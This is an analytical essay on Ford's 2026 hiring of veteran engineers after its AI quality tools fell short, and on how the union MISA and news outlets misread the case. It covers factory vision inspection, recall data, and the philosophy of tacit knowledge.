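# How unions and commentators used Ford's rehiring of veteran engineers in arguments over AI job cuts

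## What Ford did and what it said about AI

Ford, one of the largest American carmakers, has for several years issued more safety recalls in the United States than any rival. In June 2026 its executives told reporters that the company had relied too much on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated quality systems, and too little on its most experienced engineers. Over the previous three years it had added about 350 experienced engineers, whom it calls technical specialists and staff nicknamed "gray beards". They find faults in designs, teach younger engineers and correct the AI tools.

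Many news sites retold this as Ford firing its inspectors, giving their work to AI and then having to take them back. In July the Motor Industry Staff Association (MISA), a South African union of more than 75,000 members, mainly in vehicle retail and repair, cited the case as proof that AI cannot replace human judgment. Other unions and commentators have also drawn lessons from it. How well Ford's experience supports these arguments depends on details that most retellings left out, especially who the 350 were and which AI tools had disappointed the company.

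### The June 2026 briefing

On 25 June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study, for the first time since 2010. The study, run every year by the market research firm J.D. Power, surveys US owners about problems in the first 90 days with a new vehicle. Ford held its press call a day earlier, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, which draws on Bloomberg's report.

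Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company had "mistakenly" thought that bringing in AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would be enough to make a good product. Most outlets later quoted this admission. He said Ford had also neglected engineers who had worked through many product cycles, and many of them left before anyone used their knowledge to improve the AI tools. Poon said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it".

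Moore (2026) reports in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* that some of those departures were retirements. Stan (2026) writes in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that Poon was vague about the rest. According to Stan, the training data lacked the veterans' judgment, so the tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws.

Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, told Bloomberg that the automated quality systems the company had come to rely on were not delivering the expected results, Quartz (2026) reports. He also said that Ford used to "find and fix" defects after they appeared on the factory floor, but now wants engineers to catch them in the design.

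The technical specialists carry out much of that change. They have no daily production schedule to meet, and Ford likens them to internal auditors. Every week they run mandatory design reviews, in which engineers look for ways a part could fail before it goes into production. They also mentor younger colleagues, some of whom had been struggling to keep quality up, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). And they retrain the AI tools and improve how Ford collects data for them, so that the tools flag defects before components reach the assembly line. In the remarks the press reported, neither executive explained the retraining in more detail.

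Ford kept using AI. It runs more than 100,000 AI-powered tests on vehicle software, and Poon said engineers can quickly repeat the entire validation after a late code change. A new team of 40 people works only on preventing software faults.

In its release on the ranking, Ford (2026) credited a 2023 reorganization that put vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra. It also credited earlier work with suppliers, which it said had cut launch issues by 30% in a year, heavier software testing and "roughly 300 veteran engineers". Ford mentioned AI only as a help to plant operators and did not mention a mistake about it. It also disclosed that it had replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. Ford presumably changed that many managers because it saw causes of poor quality well beyond its software, so Poon's remarks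 probably give only part of the explanation.

### Quality, recalls and warranty costs

J.D. Power measures initial quality in problems per 100 vehicles, so a lower score is better. Its 2026 study used a 227-question survey of 78,514 people who had bought or leased a new vehicle, along with repair records from dealers (J.D. Power, 2026). Ford scored 152, ahead of Nissan at 156 and Buick at 162. The industry average was 175.

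A year earlier Ford had stood tenth among mainstream brands and below the industry average. Ford puts its improvement since then at 41 problems per 100 vehicles, which implies a 2025 score of 193. The whole industry got better over the same period, from 192 to 175, its largest annual gain since 1997. So roughly 17 of Ford's 41 points match the general trend and 24 are its own. (For 2023 Ford's release is less tidy: it gives the company's rank as 15th in one place and 16th in another.)

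It is hard to tell how many of those 24 points are due to the specialists. Owners in this survey can report anything that annoys them, and better cupholders did more than any other single feature to raise the industry's score. Ford's biggest gain was in infotainment, the dashboard screens and connected services, which it credits to software improvements. The specialists look for failure points in designs before production, so a part they reviewed in 2025 may not be on sale yet. Galhotra placed them "at the heart" of the quality effort, but the survey does not measure their contribution separately from that of the new managers, the supplier work or the software tests.

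Ford has done less well on recalls. By July 2025 it had issued 90 that year, already the most by any carmaker in a single year, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (2026). Stan counted 51 for 2026 by late June, still the most of any carmaker in the United States. In *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, an article for the car site Motor1, Rosenholtz expected fewer recalls in 2026 than in 2025 but possibly more vehicles affected. The recalls do not contradict the award, because, as Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) points out, the survey covers the first 90 days of ownership, while a recall can come months or years later. Galhotra similarly called recalls a lagging measure. He expects the number to fall as newer vehicles come onto the road but would not say when.

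Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, told Bloomberg TV that lower warranty and recall costs were contributing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Rogelberg puts the cost of recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024 and mentions a $570 million charge for one group of nearly 700,000 crossovers. The same article gives Ford's expected warranty and material costs for 2026 as more than $1 billion. If the annual figures covered the same costs, the saving could be several billion dollars, far more than Farley claimed, so they are unlikely to measure the same thing. Ford is probably spending less on faults than it did, but these figures do not show how much less.

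### How AiTriz and MAIVS check an assembly

Much of the coverage illustrated the story with Ford's factory cameras. Ford has two machine-vision inspection systems, which check parts or assembly steps using cameras and software trained to recognize defects. Both do narrow jobs, such as confirming that a vehicle has the right interior trim and that every electrical connector is fully seated.

The Mobile AI Vision System (MAIVS) uses ordinary smartphones and IBM's visual inspection software. According to a WardsAuto (2026) report on a presentation by Ford and IBM, a single check goes roughly as follows.

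1. A workstation beside the line identifies the vehicle and its exact build. This matters because one model can come in many versions. The Lincoln Nautilus has more than 300 configurations, according to Ford (2026), in an article on its plant in Hangzhou, China.
2. The phone photographs one area, for instance the wiring behind a door panel. It can do so automatically as the vehicle passes, and in cramped places a worker takes the picture by hand.
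3. A model on the phone classifies the picture. Engineers have trained it beforehand on images of good and bad assemblies. In Hangzhou they need only 15 to 30 images and three and a half hours to set up a new check.
4. The phone sends a pass or a fail to the plant's systems, within about two seconds in Hangzhou.
5. After a fail, the system logs the concern. The operator fixes the fault on the spot if possible, and a process coach at the station closes the case and releases the vehicle. Ford can also stop the line.

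The arrangement is meant to save time. Jason Barger, who manages vision systems for Ford's factories, said a loose connector takes a second to fix at the station. The same fix can take several hours of heavy repair if the vehicle reaches the end of the line first.

MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* explains that AiTriz uses live video, while MAIVS takes still pictures. Opsio, a technology vendor, attributes AiTriz to Beatriz Garcia Collado at Ford. During assembly, a machine-learning model checks the video for the same sort of fault, a wrong piece of trim or an improperly seated connection, so that the worker can deal with it while the vehicle is still at hand.

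Ford says MAIVS has made 150 million inspections in its North American plants and found 400,000 issues that a human worker might have missed, or about one per 375 inspections. In Hangzhou the system intercepted nearly 100 potential defects in 840,000 components, or about one in 8,400. These ratios don't show how often the cameras err, because they don't include the number of defects the cameras missed or the number of false alarms. Ford claims 99.9% accuracy for its checks in China, but that figure means little by itself, because if only one component in 8,400 is faulty, a system that passed every component would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

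### Which AI tools disappointed Ford

This procedure does not use design requirements, which specify what a part must do, such as how much heat a hose must withstand or how firmly a connector must lock. A camera on the line can detect that a hose is unattached but not that it is made of the wrong material, because every picture of a correct assembly shows the same hose. So when Poon spoke of AI ingesting the requirements, he seems to have meant software that engineers use while designing the vehicle. This reading fits his role, since he runs hardware engineering and not the plants. It also fits the remedy, since a design review takes place before there is anything to photograph.

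This reading is an inference, because Poon did not name the tools in the remarks that reached the press. Even the verb is uncertain. Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* prints two versions of the sentence, Bloomberg's with "ingesting" and The Verge's with "adjusting". The sentence is about design in both versions. Galhotra's complaint about automated quality systems is less specific and could also cover factory inspection. The Verge's article, *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes*, refers to automated systems "in production and design", so some of the cameras may have disappointed Ford too.

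CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* goes much further, reporting as fact that Ford's 900 AI cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. Neither Poon nor Galhotra said so in any quoted remark, and Ford has kept adding cameras. It told Fortune that it now has more than 1,000 across 33 plants, and Barger said it had installed 40 new inspection systems in Michigan in 2026.

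The dates also make it unlikely that the cameras caused the whole hiring drive, though they do not rule it out. If Ford added the specialists over three years, the hiring began in about 2023. Opsio, which is not a strong source, dates MAIVS to January 2024 and AiTriz to December 2024, and Ford installed large numbers of cameras only after that. If these dates are right, neither system could have prompted the first hires. But Ford had been working with IBM since 2020 and gave it an award for AI-powered inspection technology in 2021, so some form of camera inspection was in use, or close to it, before the hiring started.

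### Who the 350 were

Only some of the group had worked for Ford before. Bloomberg's headlines obscured this and called the group inspectors rather than engineers. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists one Bloomberg headline about Ford rehiring "Quality Inspectors" and another about it rehiring "'Gray Beard' Inspectors". Later accounts, including two statements from Ford, describe the group differently.

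| Account | Date in 2026 | Who the specialists were |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's headlines, in the OECD list | 25 June | Quality inspectors whom Ford rehired |
| Ford, release | 25 June | "Roughly 300 veteran engineers" whom Ford hired |
| Stan | 26 June | Engineers whom Ford rehired, newly hired or promoted |
| Rogelberg | 29 June | Former Ford employees and workers from suppliers |
| Ford's statement to Fortune, in Rogelberg | 29 June | More than 350 specialists whom Ford "hired" |
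| Ford's statement to Motor1, in Rosenholtz | 2 July | More than 350, "through internal promotions or new talent" |

None of these accounts gives the number of former employees, and neither do other writers. Rosenholtz writes "some", and Kavermann, in *Ford moves to rehire veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality*, writes "many" for former employees and supplier specialists together. The Verge uses "sometimes", which is even vaguer.

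Ford told Fortune that it had hired the specialists. A few days into the "rehired" headlines, it gave Motor1 a nearly identical statement, except that it said it had added them by promotion or as new talent. The second wording looks like a correction, although "new talent" could still include people who had left Ford and come back. Promotions may also explain the gap between 300 and 350. If the 300 in the release were all hired from outside and the 350 include promotions, about 50 were promoted. Ford has not said that the two figures count the same people.

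The confusion between inspectors and engineers matters because MISA and others argue about what kind of work AI can take over. Inspectors in a car plant check vehicles and parts during production, as AiTriz and MAIVS do, while the specialists study designs. AfroTech confused the two when it applied Ford's phrase about its engineers, "the hard-earned wisdom of decades of design", to more than 300 veteran quality inspectors.

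Rosenholtz made two more slips in the Motor1 article. Rosenholtz wrote that Farley credited the rehired engineers with the savings of hundreds of millions of dollars, but in Rogelberg's quotation, Farley was talking about warranty and recall costs coming down. Rosenholtz also wrote that Ford was bringing people back temporarily to train their own replacements. Ford said the specialists train younger staff and improve the AI, but did not mention a fixed term in its statement.

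### Whether Ford had replaced people with AI

The popular version claims not just that Ford rehired some engineers, but that it had first replaced engineers with AI. According to the summary of Bradley (2026), *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, Ford "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI". Tom's Guide ran the headline *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and Fox 2 Detroit referred to "AI-related layoffs". In an AI-generated summary in the OECD database, which the OECD does not present as its official view, AI replaced experienced engineers and 94 recalls followed. That figure is the total number of Ford recalls in 2025, for any cause, at the time MENA TECH reported it. One recall that year concerned air bags that a supplier had made incorrectly.

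Poon's quoted remarks do not support any of this. They describe engineers who left before Ford had used their knowledge and a company that expected AI to produce quality without them, but they do not describe anyone losing a job to AI.

Ford has certainly cut salaried jobs. Stan puts the fall at about 5,300 since a peak in 2020, and the headline of Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) gives a higher figure. Ford gave reasons other than AI for the cuts. In August 2022 Farley and the executive chair, Bill Ford, told staff in a memo that the company would cut about 3,000 salaried and contract jobs, mostly in the United States, Canada and India. They said Ford's costs were not competitive with those of old and new rivals, and that it needed to move resources towards electric and software-based vehicles. Another round in mid-2023 largely affected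 engineers, and Ford again said it was lowering costs. Farley made his forecasts about AI and office jobs later.

In a weaker version of the popular story, which may still be right, Ford cut engineering jobs to save money, experienced people left during the same years, and managers overestimated how much of the work AI could do. Poon's account is compatible with this version. AI would help explain why Ford thought it could do without the veterans' knowledge, but the departures would have ordinary causes such as retirement and cost cutting. Nobody has published the records that would show how many of the veterans left in the job cuts, or whether any manager counted on AI when deciding to let one go.

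Evidence from at least one factory conflicts with the popular version of what happened with inspectors. Ford added "more than 200 new inspectors" and 1,200 inspections at Kentucky Truck Plant in Louisville for the launch of the 2025 Expedition, a large SUV, according to Weborg (2025) in *Built for America*, an article on Ford's own site. It also had six times as many AI-powered inspection tools as at the previous Expedition launch. WardsAuto later gave the exact number of inspectors as 203 but attached it to the 2026 model. Ford published its figure on 30 April 2025, more than a year before the briefing, so these inspectors were not a response to the uproar over AI. Weborg does not say whether Ford kept them on after the launch.

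## MISA's statement and the argument it makes

In July 2026, MISA commented on Ford, a company on another continent, and on work that few MISA members do. Most of them sell, service or repair vehicles. MISA already believed that AI should help workers and not replace them, and it saw Ford's experience as confirmation.

### MISA and its members

A group of journeymen, or qualified craft workers, founded the first of MISA's predecessor unions in Johannesburg in June 1929. MISA took its present name in 1949 and had only 110 members a year later. It has grown quickly recently. Martlé Keyter, its chief executive officer for operations, cited more than 72,000 members in August 2025. MISA's later statement, *Artificial intelligence must not destroy local jobs*, gives a figure of more than 75,000, and its membership page now gives over 79,000. All these figures come from the union itself.

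MISA's *Gratitude for increases amidst economic turmoil* (2025), a release about a wage deal, quotes a receptionist, a booking clerk and a tyre fitter who belong to the union. MISA's constitution (2023) defines the motor industry to include dealerships, repair shops, filling stations, scrapyards and towing firms, and it opens membership to both office staff and technical workers.

MISA belongs to the Federation of Unions of South Africa (FEDUSA), a politically non-aligned body whose unions have over 500,000 members. MISA negotiates pay in the Motor Industry Bargaining Council (MIBCO), where unions and employers' organisations agree on wages and conditions for the industry. The government can extend these agreements to employers who did not sign them. According to MISA, MIBCO covers about 18,500 employers and 303,000 employees.

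The parties to MIBCO's *Collective Administrative Agreement* (2021) are two employers' organisations and two unions, MISA and the National Union of Metalworkers of South Africa (NUMSA). In August 2025 MISA signed its first MIBCO wage deal since 2010, and its first as the majority union.

### Whether MISA represents anyone in Ford's factories

Ford builds the Ranger pickup at Silverton, near Pretoria, and engines in Gqeberha. MIBCO does not set wages at such plants. Its *Definitions (M)* excludes from the motor industry establishments that assemble vehicles from new components on an assembly line, along with any parts they make on site.

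NUMSA negotiates pay in the car plants separately with the Automobile Manufacturers Employers Organisation, which represents Ford's South African company and six other carmakers (Venter, 2025). They signed their latest agreement, a three-year deal, in November 2025. NUMSA had put the employers' offer to its members in meetings at all seven companies, and a majority at five of the seven plants told the union to accept (NUMSA, 2025).

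MISA can still have members at Ford. Its constitution classes a vehicle assembly plant as an "allied" establishment, whose workers may join as affiliate members and receive union benefits but cannot vote or stand for office. TechCentral reported that Ford notified the union Solidarity "and others" when it cut jobs in South Africa in 2025, so MISA may have been among them. But MISA did not claim any of those workers as members when it wrote about Ford, and no public record shows it bargaining for anyone in a Ford factory.

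MISA does have some presence in manufacturing, because MIBCO's wage deal also covers companies that make car parts. Some MISA members may therefore inspect parts. Westerdale, in *Here's how much extra automotive workers will receive after wage negotiations*, counted workers in "automotive manufacturing" among those who would gain from the 2025 deal, which is true of parts makers but not of Ford. But the union's main concern is workers in sales and maintenance. When MISA (2026) asked the government in August 2026 to widen its plan for the car industry, Keyter objected to protecting only those who build cars and ignoring the "far larger number" who sell and maintain them.

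### The statement and its coverage

MISA's *Ford's AI setback proves human expertise is irreplaceable* is an undated press statement of about 300 words. The newspaper The Citizen reported it on 7 July 2026 in *Let down by AI* (Patel, 2026), under a headline in which MISA warns that Ford's failure proves "human judgment irreplaceable". In the summary below the headline, the newspaper stated as fact that Ford had "quietly rehired the human engineers". Both the word "quietly" and the idea that Ford had rehired the whole group match MISA's account.

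The Citizen had earlier reported, in *Mashatile urges reskilling to safeguard jobs from AI; Misa echoes his call*, that the union backed a call by South Africa's deputy president to retrain workers. No other South African outlet appears to have reported MISA's statement on Ford, and neither Ford nor any South African employers' group appears to have replied to it. Ford had already given Fortune the line in Rosenholtz's headline, that AI is "only as good as the people using it", in June, so it was not a reply to MISA.

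### The factual claims

MISA began by saying that Ford "had to rehire more than 300 veteran quality inspectors and engineers". The number is right as a minimum, but "rehire" is wrong for those who had never worked at Ford or never left.

MISA's mention of inspectors probably comes from the BBC. The Safety Critical Systems Club, an association for people who work in system safety, has reposted a BBC report that opens with a line about "human engineers". A few lines later, the BBC credits Bloomberg with the news that Ford rehired more than 300 "veteran" quality inspectors. MISA combined the two descriptions, as if Ford had rehired both engineers and inspectors.

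The BBC's report may also explain MISA's odd claim that the AI had failed to detect "supply chain" issues as well as quality problems. Galhotra told investors in October 2025 that Ford's cameras would find quality issues "at the source and help us mitigate supply disruptions". MISA described this goal as something the AI had failed to do, though neither Galhotra nor Poon reported such a failure in the remarks that the press quoted.

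MISA wrote that Ford had installed "thousands" of these cameras, but Ford's own figures are 900 and, more recently, more than 1,000. The exaggeration does little to weaken MISA's argument, which doesn't depend on the number of cameras. A more serious problem is that MISA blamed the cameras for the rehiring, saying they lacked the "contextual awareness and instinct" of seasoned professionals. Poon seems to have been talking about design software, and Ford is pleased with the cameras, describing one system to Rogelberg as "an extra set of highly precise eyes".

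Ford installed the cameras because people can miss defects. Barger, who manages the vision systems, said at the presentation WardsAuto covered that assembly is so fast and complex that defects can get past the station where a worker fits the part. Ford is not a neutral judge of its own equipment, but MISA offered no evidence that the cameras had performed badly.

Poon blamed the training of Ford's tools, and Ford's other executives did not blame a lack of instinct either. AfroTech, citing the BBC, quotes him as saying Ford had realized that its tools needed to be "trained by the most experienced individuals". If the software fails because nobody taught it what the veterans knew, Ford can try to teach it, and now pays the specialists partly to do that, whereas better training may never make up for a lack of instinct.

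Finally, Keyter called the "quiet rehiring" an acknowledgment that human intervention remains central to industrial success. Ford's executives had talked to the press about the hiring by July, though it may have been quiet while it was going on.

They acknowledged that Ford needs experienced engineers but did not say that AI is no threat to jobs. The BBC's report also quotes Farley, Ford's chief executive, predicting in June 2025 that AI "will leave a lot of white collar people behind".

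### From "did not" to "cannot"

MISA did not set out its argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Ford relied on AI and automated systems to find quality problems.
2. The systems missed some of the problems.
3. Experienced people, whom Ford brought back, put them right.
4. Therefore AI cannot replace human judgment, tacit knowledge and lived experience.

Ford's executives have confirmed that they relied on these systems and that the results disappointed them. It is less certain that the veteran engineers fixed the problems, because nobody has separated their contribution from Ford's other changes. Much of their work is also meant to prevent new faults rather than repair those the AI missed.

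Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises would show only that AI did not replace the judgment of these engineers at Ford, over a few years and with the tools the company had at the time. MISA concluded that AI cannot replace human judgment, which is a claim about every employer and every tool, including tools not yet built.

To generalize from Ford's AI to all AI, MISA would also have to assume that all AI must lack whatever Ford's AI lacked. Ford's experience cannot establish this, because a tool that fails at a task no machine could do looks, from the outside, just like one that fails because of poor training data or because managers chose the wrong product. MISA would have to support this assumption with a theory of what tacit knowledge is and why software cannot acquire it.

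One failure can still refute a sweeping promise. If an executive claims that a company needs only AI and its written design requirements to make good cars, Ford is a strong counterexample, because Poon admitted that Ford had believed roughly this. A union could reasonably cite Ford to any employer who plans to do without veteran staff and ask why that plan would go better. The employer would then have to defend the plan, and the union wouldn't need to prove that AI will never be able to do the work.

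By the end of its statement, MISA had extended its argument from Ford to "all industries" and had added creativity, "ethical stewardship" and problem solving to the things it said AI cannot replace. Ford did not say that it had tried to automate ethical stewardship, so its disappointment with AI is not evidence of whether AI can do that.

The lesson from Ford applies to some of MISA's own members more than others. The union's statement on South Africa's draft AI policy, "MISA to participate in National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Consultation", lists predictive maintenance, automated diagnostics and digital customer service as uses of AI that are already changing its trade. Ford's specialists have much more in common with a mechanic who has spent 20 years tracing unusual faults than with a booking clerk whose tasks could pass to a customer service platform. If long experience is what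 makes a worker hard to replace, the argument does little to protect people who are new to a job or whose job takes a few weeks to learn.

MISA's statement can be read more generously, since "proves" appears only in the headline. In the text, MISA wrote that Ford's step "underscores" its position, which makes the case an illustration of what the union already believed. MISA may also have used "cannot" loosely to mean "should not". In the statement on AI policy, it had written that AI "must be a partner to human innovation, not a replacement for it", which is a demand rather than a prediction. If MISA meant the same in July, it made no logical mistake, but then Ford's trouble with AI is little reason to agree with it.

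### The weaker conclusion that the case supports

Ford's experience does support a more modest conclusion, that it is risky to lose experienced staff before recording what they know and checking that the new tools work without them. By Poon's account, Ford lost many of its veterans this way. MISA came close to this conclusion when it warned of "the risks of sidelining human expertise". The warning came in a passage about 474 job cuts at Ford in South Africa, which MISA conceded were "not directly tied to automation".

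The risk is greater in car design than in many other fields because the consequences take so long to appear. If a camera on the line misses a loose connector, a later test may catch it the same day. But a weak design can pass every check and lead to a recall years later, when the person who would have spotted it has retired or works for a supplier. Until then, the company sees only the salary savings, so it can easily conclude that it did not need the veterans.

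This conclusion would hold even if AI could one day do all of the specialists' work, because the tools would still have to learn that work from somewhere. It applies to ordinary retirements as well as job cuts. But it is about timing, so it supports only part of what MISA wants. It is a reason to delay cuts until the tools have been shown to work, and to have veterans train their successors before they leave. It does not show that the jobs must last, because Ford might later need fewer specialists if the current ones succeed in passing on what they know to the software and to younger engineers.

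### The dignity of work

Keyter said in the statement that "we must never allow technology to strip away the dignity of work." This moral claim does not depend on AI failing, because an engineer who lost a job to Ford's systems would have lost just as much if the systems had caught every defect.

MISA makes similar objections when no machine is involved. When the vehicle retailer Motus retrenched 67 people, MISA complained that the company was boasting of the best sales conditions in a decade while former employees and their families suffered hardship. MISA objected to how Motus had treated people, and that complaint would stand even if Motus could run well without the workers.

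MISA would benefit from keeping its factual and moral claims separate. An employer can answer the factual claim by pointing to better software, and that answer gets stronger as the software improves, but it doesn't address the moral claim. Someone who rejects the moral claim has to argue about values, for instance that cheaper and safer cars justify some job losses if the workers get proper support. The factual claim doesn't settle the moral one either, because a person could accept that AI will never match a veteran engineer and still think a company is entitled to cut the job to save money.

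MISA does not oppose AI. Keyter said in the July statement that "AI can assist", and the union accepts that it can make companies more efficient. In its comments on the draft policy, MISA wrote that AI could create opportunity if introduced responsibly. It also warned that AI could speed up job displacement, and said that workers' question "Could I be replaced?" was legitimate.

That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot replace people, unless "replace" has two meanings. AI can replace a worker without replacing the worker's judgment if an employer dismisses someone in the belief that AI will do the job, even if the AI then does it badly. The employer may later discover the mistake and hire again, but by then the worker may have retired or found another job.

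## Whether human judgment and tacit knowledge are beyond AI

MISA did not explain why software could never acquire tacit knowledge. The concept comes from philosophy, and economists later used it to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work and not others. Those computers needed exact instructions, but today's AI can pick up skills that nobody knows how to describe, so the economists' explanation fits it much less well.

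### Polanyi's paradox

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). One of his examples was that most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers but cannot say how they do it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he had used cycling and swimming as examples. Someone who can do both still cannot explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat.

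Polanyi traced this to the way attention works. When people attend to a whole, they rely on details they are not attending to, and he argued that they are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of those details. A mechanic who hears that a bearing is worn is thinking about the bearing, not the separate noises that give it away. If asked to list the noises, the mechanic may well leave out the ones that matter.

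Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle to putting expertise into a computer. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing experts and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules. The systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but they had little commercial success. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had taken over routine work such as bookkeeping but had made little progress in jobs that need flexibility, judgment and common sense, which people understand only tacitly.

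Poon admitted that Ford had relied on AI and its design requirements. This fits the paradox well, because requirements are the part of engineering that people have managed to write down. If computers could still work only from written rules, MISA would be right that AI could not replicate the veterans' judgment.

### Why unwritten knowledge may still be learnable

Autor already saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings until it needs very little judgment, or they can use machine learning, in which software infers from examples the rules that people follow but cannot state.

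Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge was recognizing a face, which people can do but cannot explain. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, point out that software can now learn to recognize a particular person from a set of pictures, without anyone listing the person's features.

Experts can't give a programmer a rule they can't state. But their decisions may still be linked in a regular way to what they see. If enough examples contain that link, a learning system can find it, even if nobody, including the people who build the system, understands the rule.

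Machine learning, however, needs many correctly labeled examples that include whatever the expert is responding to, and new cases have to resemble the old ones. Without these conditions, the software will probably fail, even at a task that a person finds easy. MISA therefore needed to show that software could not learn what the veterans knew. Ford's experience shows only that their knowledge had not been written down and that Ford had not yet given its tools good examples of it.

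### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi had put several different things under one name. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort.
- Somatic knowledge is what the body can do but its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
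- Collective knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins writes that relational knowledge stays tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to know. Collins first met the problem in the 1970s, when he studied scientists learning to build a new type of laser. They had to learn in person from people who knew how, although much of what they learned was relational and could have been written down.

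Collins thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit as well, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". His example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in a society expect of bread. He did not rule out that "some genius" might one day explain collective knowledge too.

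He stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, so it makes little sense to ask which kind an engineer has, but the categories do help classify the separate things an engineer knows. Remembering that a sealant failed on an earlier model is relational knowledge. Feeling that a connector has clicked into place is somatic, and a factory can use a camera or a force sensor instead. Judging how loud a rattle can be before owners find it unacceptable is collective.

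Much of the knowledge Ford lost when its veterans left was probably relational, and the company could have kept that part by asking them about it before they left. To that extent, Ford's trouble is poor evidence that machines can't acquire tacit knowledge.

MISA could make a better case from collective knowledge, but that case has weakened since 2010. Language was a standard example of collective knowledge, and language models have since learned to write fluently from examples. Collins could answer that they only reproduce the results of a social life they take no part in, which is why he denies that machines have knowledge at all. Someone who agrees with him could add that tastes change, and that a model will keep applying the old tastes until its developers retrain it. That is a weakness, but an employer will mostly care whether the output is good enough, and may be content to retrain the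 model every few months.

### Checking a connector and foreseeing a failure

A camera that checks connectors has nearly everything machine learning needs. Ford's truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, builds more than 300,000 F-150 pickups a year, according to MENA TECH, so a camera there can photograph the same type of connector hundreds of thousands of times. A worker who checks an alert can label it almost at once, because the connector is either loose or sound. If engineers need more pictures of the fault, they can unplug a connector and take some.

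The factory also uses Autor's other way around the paradox, since the part, its position and the camera angle hardly change. Where people walk past or metal parts block the view, Ford can use its video system, AiTriz. *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)*, an engineering guide from 2026, treats the AI model as only one component of an inspection system, whose success also depends on consistent images and careful data preparation.

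Foreseeing how a new part will fail is much harder to learn from examples. Suppose a young engineer designs a plastic clip to hold a bundle of wires near the engine. The clip meets every written requirement, but a veteran objects, remembering that a similar clip on an older truck turned brittle after a few winters and let the wires rub through. There are no pictures of the new clip failing, because nobody has made it yet. The old truck's warranty records may list only an electrical fault and a replaced wire.

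If a veteran engineer warns that a clip will break and the designer changes it, no warranty claim will record the failure they prevented. An AI system that learns from warranty claims can therefore learn from the failures that experienced engineers missed, but not from those they prevented. Ford could supply some of the missing data by recording what veterans say in design reviews and why, and by testing rejected designs until they break.

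The missing evidence also makes the veterans' reputation hard to verify. Nobody will ever find out whether the original clip would have lasted 20 years. If it would have, the objection cost Ford money for nothing. Veterans may be better than any software at foreseeing failures, but the lack of data that makes their skill hard to teach to a machine also makes it hard to measure.

### A worked example of factory inspection

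Even where AI has plenty of examples, a system that sounds very accurate can leave people with a lot to do. A hypothetical factory checks 100,000 connections, of which 100 are faulty. Its camera system catches 95% of the faulty connections and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. People would then have to check 1,094 flagged connections, of which 999 are good, and the system would still miss five faulty ones.

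The system finds 95 faults and misses 5. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 99,900 good connections, or 999 of them. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts are real, just under 9%, because good connections are so much more common than bad ones.

A worker who tugs at each flagged connector can sort these out. At ten seconds each, the 1,094 alerts take about three hours, compared with 278 hours for checking all 100,000 connections by hand. But the worker won't catch the 5 missed faults, because the system never flags them. People also tend to stop looking closely after many false alarms in a row. If the worker wrongly dismissed one in ten of the real alerts, nine or ten more faults would get through, about twice as many as the camera missed.

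Better software would change the numbers as follows.

| System | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches 99% of faults | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% of good parts | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |
| Both improvements | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

Catching more faults protects customers but hardly reduces the worker's load. Cutting false alarms by 90% leaves the worker 195 alerts to check instead of 1,094. Reducing false alarms matters more when faults are rarer. If faults were as rare as the defects that Ford's system intercepted in Hangzhou, about one in 8,400, only about 1% of the original system's alerts would be correct.

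The factory needs a person mainly because the software makes mistakes that someone can resolve by tugging on a cable. That takes little tacit knowledge, and the need for it shrinks as the software improves.

### How accurately people and machines inspect

MISA compared AI with seasoned professionals, but people are not especially good at repetitive inspection. *DualFusionNet*, a 2026 paper on inspecting fabric and zippers, cites earlier work in which manual inspection found only 60% to 75% of defects and inspectors could concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes. It also cites a fabric production line where people classified 75% of the images correctly, while an automated system detected 96.6% of defects in a sixteenth of the time. These figures are second-hand, the paper promotes an automated system, and a zipper is much simpler than a car. But fatigue from monotonous work affects car plants too.

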